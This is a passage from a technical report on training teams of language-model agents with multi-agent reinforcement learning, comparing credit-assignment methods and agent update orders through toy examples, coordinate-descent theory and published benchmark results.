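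A two-agent game shows what happens when the additive model is wrong. Each agent picks a number from four options, and the team gains 1 if the sum is even and loses 1 if it is odd. No number is good or bad in itself, because its value depends entirely on the other agent's choice. Deshmukh and colleagues call this the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or". They compared the basic model with one that also has a term for every pair of actions:

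| Method | Regret, additive reward | Regret, XOR reward |
|---|---|---|
| COSAC, separate terms only | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| COSAC, with pair terms | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| MA-GRPO | 0.215 | 0.104 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.215 | 0.103 |

On the XOR reward, basic COSAC did worse than MA-GRPO, but adding the pair terms made it the best method. With an additive reward, the same terms only added noise. A trainer therefore has to know something about the reward's structure or collect enough data to fit a richer model. Language-model pipelines will probably need the pair terms, because a program that is right for one plan may be wrong for another.

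COSAC also learned faster in simulated robot assembly, but it did not always end with the highest reward. Five agents placed weights on a beam and tried to keep it level. When the placements were slightly random, COSAC had a higher average reward over training than MA-GRPO or HA-GRPO, but its final reward was lower, at 0.977 compared with 0.980 and 0.989. The researchers tuned the training settings for COSAC and used the same settings for every method.

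### Tests with language models

In the first language-model test, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, each with its own adapter, answered school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. The reward was the share of agents with the correct answer, a score for agreeing on it, or a mixture of the two. COSAC sorted the messages by answer letter, the only part of a message that affects these rewards.

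One recorded run shows how MA-GRPO and COSAC assign credit differently. The question was which of four materials would spread out to fill a larger container, and the correct answer was air. The first and last agents chose air, the middle two chose water, and the reward was 0.5. MA-GRPO assigned all four agents an advantage of −0.016. COSAC assigned them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so only the agents with the correct answer received positive credit.

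COSAC learned fastest with all three rewards, and its lead was largest when the reward required agreement. But the test used only ten questions, with one training run for each. The team was trained on the same question for 25 iterations, so the results show how quickly it learned to answer that question, not whether it improved at science questions in general.

The second test used the four-agent coding team from the start of this report, with Qwen3-1.7B models and ten short exercises from the MBPP benchmark. COSAC sorted each agent's messages into at most eight groups by similarity of meaning, and also fitted pair terms. Averaged over training, the final programs passed 94.8% of the tests with COSAC and 86.7% with MA-GRPO.

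This result is fragile. The difference has a p-value of 0.051, and Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only exploratory because it treats three runs on the same exercise as independent. One exercise, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81% of the gain. COSAC averaged 0.964 on it and MA-GRPO averaged 0.305. On the other nine exercises, COSAC averaged 0.946 and MA-GRPO 0.929. COSAC was ahead on four of the ten exercises, behind on four and level on two.

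COSAC's learning rate was also four times the other method's, to make up for its smaller advantages, and nobody tuned either method on these exercises. Both methods used 12 rollouts per iteration, but COSAC also generated continuations, so it probably produced several times as much text. With eight groups per agent, its reward model would have 416 terms, while a run of 30 iterations provides only 360 rollouts. The ridge regression's penalty makes it possible to fit the model anyway, but many of the pair terms must be estimated from little or no data.

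COSAC updated agents in the speaking order in every experiment. The experiments therefore compare ways of assigning credit and do not show that the speaking order is better than a different order.

### An example that favours the reverse order

Updating agents in speaking order can lead a team to a poor result even when every credit is exact. In a constructed example, agent 1 chooses A or B at random. Agent 2 sees the choice and can reply with x or y, but at first always replies x.

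| | Reply x | Reply y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 10 |

The expected reward at the start is 3. We assume each update finds the agent's best response to every input in its training data and leaves its other responses unchanged.

If the last agent updates first, agent 2 trains on both A and B. It keeps x as its reply to A and learns to answer B with y, which raises the expected reward to 8. When agent 1 then updates, A earns 6 and B earns 10, so it learns to always choose B, and the team reaches 10 in one stage.

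If agent 1 updates first, agent 2 still answers everything with x. A earns 6 and B earns 0, so agent 1 switches to always choosing A. The trainer then collects fresh rollouts for agent 2, but all of them contain A, so agent 2 never learns to answer B with y. In the next stage B still earns 0, so agent 1 keeps choosing A, and the team stays at a Nash equilibrium with a reward of 6.

Exploration can solve this problem. If agent 1 must choose B at least 5% of the time, agent 2 can still learn the right reply to it, and agent 1 will switch to B in the second stage. The expected reward then rises only to 9.8, because agent 1 must also keep choosing A 5% of the time. In practice, B also has to appear in the training data, and at a 5% rate, a batch of 16 rollouts has a 44% chance of containing no B.

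The old batch works too. Half of its rollouts contain B, so agent 2 can learn from them even though the updated agent 1 has zero probability of choosing B. COSAC's outdated prefixes are an advantage here. Exact importance weights would remove this advantage, because that zero probability would give every rollout with B a weight of zero.

| Training scheme | Reward after stage 1 | Reward after stage 2 |
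|---|---|---|
| Last to first | 10 | 10 |
| First to last, fresh rollouts | 6 | 6 |
| First to last, old batch with exact importance weights | 6 | 6 |
| First to last, old batch without weights | 6 | 10 |
| First to last, fresh rollouts, at least 5% exploration | 6.2 | 9.8 |

The reverse order succeeds because agent 2 finishes learning before agent 1 changes. Small update steps can remove this advantage. Suppose agent 2 starts by answering B with y 10% of the time, and each update can multiply the probability of an output by at most 1.2. Agent 1 will prefer B only once agent 2 answers it with y more than 60% of the time, which takes ten stages. But agent 1 needs only four stages to go from choosing A half the time to always choosing it. The team then ends up with a reward of 6 in the reverse order as well.

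Agents that act without seeing one another have no first or last speaker, and the effect of update order on them works differently.

### Training from the last turn to the first

The reverse order comes from backward induction, a standard way to solve games with several moves. The last player finds the best reply to every possible history, the player before it chooses with those replies in mind, and so on back to the start. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a single language model that takes several turns on a task. It treats each turn as a separate virtual agent and updates the turns from last to first. According to the paper's theorem, any team policy to which these updates converge is the best possible one. This is a stronger result than Kuba and colleagues' proof for random orders, which guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

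However, the theorem also requires that every history that matters keeps appearing during training. If agent 1 in the example starts by always choosing A, agent 2's reply to B has no effect on the expected reward, and training can stay at 6 in the reverse order too. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also trains in reverse order, from a single model's last turn to its first, and its convergence theorem assumes enough exploration at every turn.

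When the agents update in reverse order, only the recorded continuations go out of date. SeeUPO keeps one batch per stage and corrects it with importance weights like HAPPO's, which here cover all the turns after the current one.

Hu and colleagues compared three update orders with Qwen3-14B on two benchmarks. AppWorld tests whether a model can complete tasks in a simulated set of apps, and BFCL v4 tests its use of software functions. The scores are average success rates over four attempts.

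| Training | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| SeeUPO, last to first | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| SeeUPO, first to last | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SeeUPO, random order | 33.3% | 51.3% |
| GRPO | 40.4% | 44.5% |

Last-to-first training did best on both benchmarks, but first-to-last training also beat GRPO by a wide margin. The AppWorld percentages imply a test set of 57 tasks, of which the model solved 46 at least once in four attempts after last-to-first training and 43 after first-to-last training. The chosen way of standardising advantages made a larger difference than the update order. Without it, the AppWorld score fell from 63.6% to 39.9%.

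Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results of random orders to the loss of backward induction. But first-to-last training doesn't use backward induction either, and it scored 23 points higher than random orders on AppWorld, so something else must explain most of that gap.

RTPO replaces the outdated continuations instead of reweighting them:

1. The model completes a run, and the algorithm saves the state of the environment before each turn.
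2. The algorithm returns to the last turn, samples several new responses from the same saved state, and collects their rewards.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and updates the model on that turn's tokens only.
4. It moves back one turn and samples new responses there. The updated model continues each of them to the end of the task, and the algorithm repeats step 3.

The original run determines only which prefixes the model trains on. In a team with separate weights, the saved prefixes would still be current because the earlier agents would not have changed yet, and the updated later agents would write every continuation. This procedure would therefore provide data as up to date as TeamTR's fresh rollouts without generating the prefixes again. It requires a real reward for every continuation and an environment that the trainer can return to an earlier state.

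SeeUPO and RTPO both use one model for all turns, so an update for an early turn also changes the later turns that the theory treats as fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that a large model can learn to behave differently at each turn. A pipeline whose agents have their own adapters would meet the assumption better, but the experiments do not include one.

Li and colleagues tested whether fresh continuations help by comparing RTPO with a version that reuses the original continuations and applies capped importance weights. The table shows how many questions each version answered correctly on four benchmarks that require web searches or specialist knowledge.

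| Benchmark | Questions | Reused continuations | Fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 103 | 24 | 30 |
| XBench | 100 | 8 | 15 |
| WebWalkerQA | 200 | 12 | 19 |
| HLE | 2,096 | 261 | 254 |

Fresh continuations gave 20 more correct answers on the 403 questions in the first three benchmarks, and 7 fewer on HLE. Li and colleagues suggest that HLE questions need shorter searches, so fewer later turns can go out of date.

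## What theory says about the update order

In a pipeline, the update order determines which part of an old rollout goes out of date. The order also matters when agents act at the same time and every update uses exact, current data. The improvement guarantee may hold for every order, but the order can change how fast the reward rises and where training ends.

Most results for teams of policies concern only the guarantee. Speed and final results are better understood for block coordinate optimisation, which improves one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. Training agents one at a time fits this description if each agent's weights are a block and the expected reward J is the objective. Wang and colleagues describe A2PO in these terms.

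### What "any order" guarantees

The lower bound that Kuba and colleagues proved holds for every update order, and so do the bounds for SAT and TeamTR. Xie and colleagues add in the SAT paper that the value of their bound "can still depend on the realized order", so the lower limit on the change in reward may be much higher for one order than for another.

In the earlier distance example, J = 5 + p + 4q − 10pq, where p and q are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 convert. Starting from p = q = 0, a stage of full best responses raises the reward by 1 if agent 1 updates first and by 4 if agent 2 does.

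The penalty terms can also depend on the order. With fresh rollouts, TeamTR's penalty is proportional to the sum of √δ_i over the agents, which is the same in every order if each agent keeps its own limit δ_i. With stale rollouts, each update also shifts the contexts for every later agent, so Xie and colleagues' penalty is proportional to

n·√δ_1 + (n − 1)·√δ_2 + … + √δ_n

where δ_1 belongs to the agent that goes first. Suppose two agents have a limit of 0.01 and a third has 0.04. The sum is 0.9 if the third agent goes first and 0.7 if it goes last. This favours leaving the largest step until the end, and A2PO's narrower clipping range for early agents follows similar reasoning. But the penalty is only half of the bound. An agent that takes a large step may also have the most to gain, and the formula does not show how its gain depends on its place in the order.

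### How the order can select the outcome

If each update is a full best response, the team in the example reaches a Nash equilibrium by the end of the first stage, with a reward of 6 or 9. Later stages don't change the result, whatever order they use. If the trainer draws the order at random, half of all training runs end at 6 and half at 9.

Smaller updates give a different result. Suppose each agent changes its probability by 0.1 times the slope of J, keeping it between 0 and 1. The slope is 1 − 10q for agent 1 and 4 − 10p for agent 2.

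| After stage | Agent 1 first: p, q | Reward | Agent 2 first: p, q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 5.0 | 0, 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 6.0 | 0, 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0.7 | 7.8 | 0, 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 9.0 | 0, 1 | 9.0 |

Both orders now reach 9. When agent 1 goes first, it moves only slightly towards converting before agent 2 responds. Agent 2's slope is steeper, so q soon passes 0.1, after which agent 1 does better by moving back. The order still affects the speed, since starting with agent 2 gives a higher reward after each of the first two stages.

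### Why the effect shrinks with the step size

The same thing happens with any smooth reward J. Let x and y be the weights of two agents, and let g_1 and g_2 be the slopes of J with respect to x and y at the start of a stage. Let H be the mixed second derivative of J, which measures how much one agent's slope changes when the other agent's weights change. Each agent takes a gradient step of size h.

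If agent 1 goes first, it moves by h·g_1. This changes agent 2's slope by about H·h·g_1, and agent 2 then multiplies its new slope by h. Leaving out terms of order h³, the weights after the stage are

agent 1 first: x + h·g_1 and y + h·g_2 + h²·H·g_1

agent 2 first: x + h·g_1 + h²·H·g_2 and y + h·g_2

The two results differ by h²·H·g_2 in x and by h²·H·g_1 in y. With more agents, each agent's update gains one such term for every agent updated before it. To this accuracy, the order matters only through which agent in each pair updates first, and it has no effect for pairs that do not interact.

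The difference in reward between the two orders is smaller still, of order h³. The extra movement in x changes the reward by about g_1·h²·H·g_2, and the extra movement in y changes it by the same amount, so these changes cancel when the two orders are compared. In the example, H is −10 and the starting slopes are 1 and 4. With h = 0.01, the reward after one stage is 5.1621 if agent 1 goes first and 5.1636 if agent 2 does.

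A KL limit of δ lets each update move the weights by a distance h that is roughly proportional to √δ. The update order changes the weights after one stage by an amount roughly proportional to h², and so to δ. Covering a given distance takes about 1/h stages, so over a training run these differences add up to a total roughly proportional to h. Smaller steps therefore still reduce the total effect of the update order.

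Even a small difference can decide the outcome if the team starts close to the boundary between two results. In the example, very small steps lead to 9 whenever p − q starts below 0.3 and to 6 whenever it starts above. If q starts at 0 and the step size h is 0.1, the order decides the result for any starting p between about 0.24 and 0.34. The team ends at 6 if agent 1 goes first and at 9 if agent 2 does. With h = 0.01, the range narrows to about 0.295 to 0.305.

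SAT's convergence theorem applies to a substitute objective G, the sum of the agents' training objectives in one stage. It shows that the average squared size of the gradient steps falls in proportion to 1/K after K updates. Each term in G treats the earlier agents' updates as fixed and depends only on one agent's weights. The mixed second derivatives of G are therefore zero by construction, so the theorem leaves out the interaction that makes the order matter for J.

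In the example with full best responses, the two orders produce different versions of G. If agent 1 goes first and switches, G = p − 6q, which is largest at p = 1 and q = 0. If agent 2 goes first, G = 4q − 9p, which is largest at p = 0 and q = 1. Convergence on either G does not show which of the two is better for the team. The rate can also have little effect, because each stage contains only one update per agent before G changes.

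### A fixed order that never settles

Under a fixed order, training can also fail to reach any equilibrium. Suppose three agents each write part of a program, using either miles or kilometres, and the reward is 1 if all three use the same unit and 0 otherwise. Agents 1 and 3 start with miles and agent 2 with kilometres. The agents update in the order 1, 2, 3, and each picks a best response.

Agent 1's teammates disagree, so the reward is 0 whatever it does, and both units are best responses. Suppose it switches to kilometres. Now agents 1 and 3 disagree, so agent 2 is indifferent too, and suppose it switches to miles. Agent 3 is then indifferent as well and switches to kilometres. The stage ends with kilometres, miles, kilometres. Every agent has switched units, and the next stage can switch them all back. The reward never falls, but it also never rises above 0. Before each update, the agent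 due to update after the current one could have raised the reward to 1 by switching, but the current agent's switch makes that impossible.

This cycle depends on how agents break ties. The mathematician M. J. D. Powell published an example in 1973 in which each switch brings a small real gain. Written as a reward, the function given in Wright's survey *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) is

J = x_1·x_2 + x_2·x_3 + x_1·x_3 − Σ (|x_i| − 1)₊²

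where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The best response for each variable has the same sign as the sum of the other two, and its size is 1 plus half the size of that sum. Start at (−1.08, 1.04, −1.02). The other two variables add up to 0.02, so x_1 moves to 1.01. Then x_2 moves to −1.005 and x_3 to 1.0025. The signs have all flipped, as in the program example, and they keep flipping in later stages. The reward rises from about −1.09 towards −1 and never passes it, although setting all three variables to 1 would give 3.

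According to the survey, small perturbations destroy the cycle, and a random order should come close to a solution within a few steps. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) notes that all but one of Powell's other examples are similarly unstable. Training on sampled rollouts adds noise to every update, so a team of language models is unlikely to repeat such a cycle exactly.

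The program example also shows why Kuba and colleagues assume that every update order has a positive probability. Every agent's gain shrinks to zero as the reward settles, but their proof uses only the first agent's gain, which is measured from the team at the start of the stage. A later agent's gain is measured after its teammates have moved, so it can be zero even if that agent could have improved the original team. In the example, agent 2's gain is zero in every stage, but the agent could have raised the reward to 1 if it had gone first.

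The theorem's condition is stronger than necessary, because the proof requires only that each agent keeps getting turns to go first. With eight agents, eight of the 40,320 possible orders are enough if each starts with a different agent.

For tasks with more than one step, a fixed order may be enough. The ideal procedure subtracts a penalty equal to C times the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies. In a one-step task, the discount factor γ can be 0, which makes C zero and allows the endless switching. When C is positive, an indifferent agent keeps its old policy, because any change would incur the penalty. In the program example, agent 1 would then stay with miles, and agent 2 would switch to miles and bring the reward to 1.

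The same idea works more generally. If the first agent's penalised gain shrinks to zero, its update must shrink too. The second agent then faces almost the same team as at the start of the stage, so if its own gain also shrinks to zero, it has nothing left to improve. Repeating this argument for each agent suggests that the exact penalised procedure also reaches equilibria under a fixed order.

Results from coordinate optimisation support this. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) reports that updates with a penalty on the squared distance moved do converge on Powell's example. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion for methods that require each step to bring a gain in proportion to its size. This requirement forces the steps to shrink to zero, which rules out permanent cycling. The paper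 conjectures that such methods may still spend a long time near Powell's cycle before leaving it.

Even without cycling, the policies may never converge. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) constructs a smooth convex function on which alternating between two variables produces a sequence that never converges. This is compatible with Kuba and colleagues' theorem, which describes limit points but does not guarantee that the sequence of policies converges to one of them.

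### Fixed, random and greedy orders

Most of the theory on speed is about minimising convex functions, which is equivalent to maximising concave rewards. A smooth concave reward has no inferior equilibria, so every sensible update order leads to the best result, and the choice of order affects only the speed.

Sun and Ye (2016), in *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent*, compare updating n variables in a fixed cycle with picking one at random each time. They construct a quadratic example in which the fixed cycle takes on the order of n² times as many operations. All n! fixed orders are equally slow in this example, and small changes to the function don't remove the gap.

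This result is a poor guide for small teams. Taken literally, Sun and Ye's lower bound implies a slowdown of n²/40, which exceeds 1 only with seven or more variables. In their experiments with dozens of kinds of random quadratic functions, the gap was far smaller than the worst case. The fixed cycle was slow mainly when the variables interacted strongly, which agrees with the role of H in the derivation above.

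With two agents, a fixed order can be faster than a random one. Suppose one agent controls x, the other controls y, and they share the reward J = −x²/2 − y²/2 − c·x·y, where c is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly they interact. The best reward is 0, at x = y = 0. If each update moves an agent exactly to its best response, then after the first update, every update that switches to the other agent multiplies the shortfall from the best reward by c². A fixed order is faster here because it always alternates, whereas a random order sometimes updates the same agent twice in a row, and the second update changes nothing.

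| Average shortfall left after two updates | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 6% | 66% |
| Order reshuffled each stage | 16% | 73% |
| Agent drawn at random for each update | 39% | 82% |

The advantage comes from updating each agent all the way to its best response. If a trust region stops an agent well short of that point, updating the same agent again still makes progress.

HATRPO and HAPPO use reshuffling, the scheme in the middle row, which is the hardest to analyse. The survey *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* reports that reshuffling has beaten independent random draws in several settings, but that a theoretical explanation "remains elusive". Sun and Ye report that the best known speed guarantees for reshuffling are almost the same as for a fixed cycle, except in some special cases. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on non-negative matrix factorisation, a non-convex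 problem, in which reshuffling did better than a fixed cycle.

The Gauss–Southwell rule is a greedy order that updates the block with the largest gradient. A gradient step of size 1/L on variable i improves the objective by at least g_i² / (2L), where g_i is the slope along variable i and L limits how fast the slope can change along any one variable. Choosing among n variables at random gives the average of these gains, while the greedy rule gives the largest, which can be up to n times the average. In the distance example, the squared slopes at the start are 1 and 16, so the rule picks agent 2, and updating agent 2 first leads to the better equilibrium.

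Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Nutini and colleagues, which found that the greedy rule needs fewer updates than random choice except in extreme cases. Each greedy update takes more computation, because the rule has to compare the gradients of all the blocks. Nutini and colleagues also proposed dividing each block's gradient by √L_i, where L_i is the limit on how fast that gradient can change when only that block is updated. If two blocks have equal gradients, this favours the one with the smaller L_i, because a longer step is safe there.

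The greedy rule can pick the wrong agent to update first when there are several equilibria. Suppose agent 2 in the distance example gets a third option, which is to rewrite its half to expect kilometres. With that rewrite, all ten tests pass if agent 1 converts, and none pass if it doesn't. At the start, agent 1 can still gain 1 and agent 2 can gain 4, so the greedy rule updates agent 2 first. The team ends at 9, because agent 1 then gains nothing by converting. If agent 1 goes first, it converts for a gain of 1, agent 2 responds with the rewrite, and the team reaches 10.

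### Which assumptions carry over to policies

| Assumption in coordinate optimisation | Does it hold for a team of policies? |
|---|---|
| One objective, separate blocks | Yes, with a shared reward and separate weights |
| A smooth objective | Usually, for language models with a fixed limit on length |
| Limits and penalties apply to each block separately | Yes, if each agent has its own trust region |
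| A concave objective | No |
| A unique best response for each block | Not in general |
| Exact values or gradients | No, training estimates them from rollouts |
| A free choice of block at every update | No, each agent has one turn per stage |

Giving each agent its own trust region avoids a problem with coordinate methods. Shi and colleagues show that these methods can get stuck when a non-smooth term ties variables together, because improvement then requires moving two variables at once. A single KL budget for the whole team would tie the agents together and make the update order matter more, since the first agent could use up the entire budget.

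The most serious gap is that J is not concave. Even in a one-step task where policies can be set freely, J contains products of the agents' probabilities, such as the −10pq in the distance example. These products create inferior equilibria, so results about how quickly an order reaches the optimum do not show which equilibrium a team will reach. With neural networks, each agent's own problem is not concave either, so training may stop before the agent reaches its best response.

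The survey cites a result by Bertsekas that applies to fixed orders and does not require concavity, but does require each variable to have a unique best value given the others. The program example violates this condition because its agents often have several equally good choices. If an agent can set its policy freely in each situation, a positive KL penalty makes its best response unique in the situations it visits. Clipping does not guarantee a unique best response, because its objective can be flat over a range of policies.

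Estimated gradients weaken the case for a greedy order in particular. With few rollouts, the agent with the largest estimated gradient may just have the noisiest estimate. Gradient sizes also depend on how a model represents its policy, so comparing a small model with a large one can be misleading even without noise.

Limiting each model to one turn per stage removes much of the greedy rule's theoretical advantage. The rule gains speed partly by returning to the same block whenever that block offers the most improvement, and by leaving other blocks unchanged for a long time. With one turn per stage, it can only choose the order of updates within the stage. Wang and colleagues drew inspiration from the Gauss–Southwell rule for A2PO's selection rule and left a theoretical analysis of such rules to future work.

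## Rules for choosing the order and their measured effect

When each agent gets one turn per stage, a rule for the update order only has to put the agents in a list. The published schemes use four main rules:

| Rule | How it picks the next agent | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Follows the same list in every stage | None |
| Random | Follows a new shuffle in every stage | None |
| Greedy | Takes the remaining agent with the largest average absolute advantage | Advantages of all remaining agents, at every pick |
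| Semi-greedy | Alternates between a random pick and a greedy one | Advantages of all remaining agents, at every second pick |

HATRPO and HAPPO shuffle the agents, as does HASAC, a later algorithm that builds on the same theory. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026) also shuffles the agents, but adds a fixed order for the learning signals within each agent's turn. Each agent learns from several critics, networks that estimate the value of actions. One critic covers the agent alone, and the others cover larger groups. The agent updates on the critic with the smallest group first and the largest last, so that its teammates then train alongside its most cooperative version.

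A rule can also use the training data to choose the order. Xie and colleagues note that SAT's improvement bound holds for these orders, so it covers greedy rules.

### What A2PO's rule computes

A2PO's semi-greedy rule ranks agents by the average absolute value of their advantages. A plain average would not separate them, because an agent's advantages average to zero over its own policy. The absolute value measures how much the agent's choices affect the reward while its teammates stay the same. An update can add at most ε times the average absolute advantage to PPO's clipped objective.

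In the distance example, suppose both agents start by converting half the time. Averaged over agent 2's choices, agent 1's two options have advantages of +2 and −2. Agent 2's options have +0.5 and −0.5, so a greedy rule updates agent 1 first. If both updates are full best responses, agent 1 stops converting, agent 2 then always converts, and the team reaches a reward of 9. In the opposite order, it ends at 6. But the version of this example with a third option showed that the rule isn't reliable.

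The ranking requires a separate advantage for each agent, because the average absolute value of the joint advantage, 2.5 in this example, is the same for both. In practice, Wang and colleagues give each agent its own value network, so the estimates can differ, but some of the difference may come from errors in the networks. Even if an agent's choices had no effect on the reward, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 would give it an average absolute advantage of about 0.8.

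The greedy rule is hard to apply to language-model teams. Plain GRPO and TeamTR use one advantage per rollout, so agents that speak equally often in every rollout have identical averages, and the rule cannot rank them. COSAC's separate credits would make a ranking possible, but COSAC always updates agents in speaking order.

### Why the rule mixes greedy and random picks

Wang and colleagues argue that a purely greedy rule can make training converge too early. Their rule therefore alternates between random and greedy picks, starting with a random one.

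If three agents A, B and C rank in that order from largest to smallest average absolute advantage throughout the stage, the semi-greedy rule produces the orders A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B with equal probability. A never goes last, but it is no more likely than the others to go first. With two agents, the rule is the same as a random order, because only one agent remains for the greedy pick.

Picking the first agent at random also fits the theory better than picking it greedily. Kuba and colleagues' convergence proof relies on every agent continuing to go first in some stages, which a purely greedy rule does not ensure.

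Each update changes the advantages of the agents not yet updated, so a strict version of the rule has to recalculate them during the stage. Wang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 estimates, which is 3 for three agents and 45 for ten. These estimates reuse the existing batch, so they need no new rollouts. Even so, the published implementation avoids the recalculation by ranking all the agents once, from largest to smallest advantage. This ranking ignores the effect of each update on the remaining agents, and Wang and colleagues do not explain where the random picks enter it.

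The rule takes little time in practice. Across six tasks, A2PO spent between 2% less and 26% more time on updates than HAPPO, and that difference includes the time A2PO spends correcting the advantages. Wang and colleagues also grouped agents into blocks, using only two or three on 11 of 12 StarCraft II maps, which left few possible orders to choose from.

### A2PO's comparison of the rules

Wang and colleagues compared the semi-greedy rule with a fixed order, a random order and a purely greedy order. They also tested reversed versions of the greedy and semi-greedy rules, which start with the agent with the smallest average absolute advantage. In the main comparison, the semi-greedy rule did best on every task. The rule mattered less when the agents were similar or had symmetric roles.

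The results appear as learning curves, and the accompanying text includes neither final scores nor the number of training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the differences exceed the noise, which was large on some tasks. In A2PO's main StarCraft II results, the standard deviation of the win rate ranged from 0 to 19.8 percentage points across maps.

On a difficult StarCraft II map, one agent usually had the smallest average absolute advantage under fixed and random orders, but its advantage was comparable with the others' under the greedy rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy selection helps agents that otherwise get a weak training signal. These results show a more even signal across the team, but they don't measure how much of the team's reward comes from it.

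In A2PO, the order also affects step size, because earlier agents get a narrower clipping range. A fixed order always restricts the same agent most, whereas a greedy rule most restricts the agent with the most to gain. Later agents also train on staler data. Comparing the two rules therefore measures the combined effect of order, step size and staleness. On the StarCraft II maps, the agents also shared one set of weights, so each update changed every agent.

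### A test with language models

One experiment in the TeamTR paper varies only the update order. Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen3-8B models for 30 stages with each order and ran each version three times. The accuracy figures are averages with standard deviations.

| Update order | Accuracy on AIME24 | Agreement on the correct answer | Stale–fresh gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 87.2% ± 1.4 | 87.8% | 0.09 |
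| 3, 2, 1 | 86.9% ± 1.5 | 87.1% | 0.10 |
| New random order in each stage | 87.5% ± 1.3 | 88.3% | 0.08 |
| Full TeamTR, order not stated | 88.1% ± 1.2 | 89.1% | 0.08 |

The best and worst of the three named orders differ by 0.6 points of accuracy. With three runs each, the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 3.2 points either way, so the results are consistent with no effect or with a difference of 3 points. Random order does best on all three measures, but the measures come from the same training runs, so they are not independent evidence.

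The last row also indicates how noisy the results are. If full TeamTR used one of the three named orders, two sets of runs with the same settings differed by at least 0.6 points, which is the gap between the best and worst orders.

Even an effect of a few points would be small compared with the 17 to 20 points TeamTR lost without fresh rollouts or without a trust region.

This team was also unlikely to show a large effect. Its three agents are copies of the same base model and take turns in a fixed rotation. If they were fully interchangeable, reversing the update order would do little more than renumber them. The experiment is weaker evidence about teams whose members have different jobs, such as a planner, a coder and a reviewer.

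### Comparing random orders with the theory

In the earlier analysis of small steps, the order matters, to a first approximation, only through which agent in each pair updates first. Reversing an order changes which agent goes first in every pair, and a random order puts each agent first in half of its pairs on average. A random order should therefore score about halfway between any fixed order and its reverse, which allows a further check.

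The table applies this to TeamTR and to Hu and colleagues' SeeUPO experiment, in which they trained a single model on the separate turns of a task.

| Experiment | First to last | Last to first | Halfway point | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTR, AIME24 | 87.2% | 86.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| SeeUPO, AppWorld | 56.1% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 33.3% |
| SeeUPO, BFCL v4 | 54.3% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 51.3% |

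TeamTR's result agrees with the prediction within its noise. SeeUPO's random order is almost 27 points below the halfway point on AppWorld, so small interactions between pairs of updates cannot explain that result. SeeUPO's turns share one set of model weights, and its importance weights cover different turns under different orders. Either could make random orders unstable, or a few training runs may have gone badly. The result is a reason for caution about random orders in SeeUPO, but it is weak evidence about teams with separate model weights.

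### Why the results may differ

Wang and colleagues found a visible benefit from their rule, while Xie and colleagues found no clear difference between orders. Several features of the experiments could account for this:

- **Step size.** A2PO made between 5 and 15 passes over each batch on the StarCraft II maps, with a clipping range of up to 0.2. TeamTR aimed to keep the average KL divergence within 0.01 per message. Smaller steps should reduce the effect of the order.
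- **Differences between agents.** Wang and colleagues saw the clearest effects when agents had different roles. The agents that control different joints of one simulated robot also depend strongly on each other, because every joint affects the robot's balance.
- **Stale data.** An agent's place in the order determines how stale its rollouts are in A2PO, but not in TeamTR.

None of the experiments varied these features together with the order, so their relative importance is unknown.

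Update order should also matter less when agents learn from recorded data, without running the team during training, because early updates cannot change the data that later agents receive. In some of these offline methods, however, "order" does not refer to the order of updates. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent order to model the recorded behaviour. Its method, OMSD, learns how the first agent acts, then how the second acts given the first agent's action, and so on. A penalty then keeps each agent's new policy close to the recorded behaviour.

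Suppose two robots earn a reward only if they go to the same apple, and the recordings show both going left half the time and both going right the other half. If the method modelled each robot separately, the combined model would send them to different apples half the time. Modelling the second robot's choice given the first robot's choice removes this error, whichever robot comes first. By the chain rule of probability, every order describes the same joint behaviour exactly, so the order can matter only through errors in the learned models or the way training uses them. If OMSD performs equally well under different orders, that does not show that the order of updates is unimportant.

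### An experiment that would measure the effect

A better test would use a team in which the order has a fair chance to matter, such as a planner, a coder and a reviewer with separate adapters. The speaking order would stay fixed, and the experiment would proceed as follows:

1. Train the team from the same starting weights under all six update orders and under random shuffling. Keep the tasks, the KL limit and the number of rollouts per update the same, and do not let the clipping range depend on an agent's place in the order.
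2. Collect fresh rollouts before every update. Then repeat the experiment with reused rollouts, to find out how much of the effect comes from stale data.
3. Repeat the comparison with KL limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If small interactions between updates cause the effect, it should be about ten times as large at the highest limit as at the lowest.
4. Add a greedy rule that uses separate credits for each agent. Choose the agent with one half of the rollouts and train it on the other half, so that a lucky estimate does not influence both steps.
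5. Record the reward after every stage and the final reward of every run.

Individual runs matter because an average can hide two different outcomes, such as the final rewards of 6 and 9 under random orders in the distance example.

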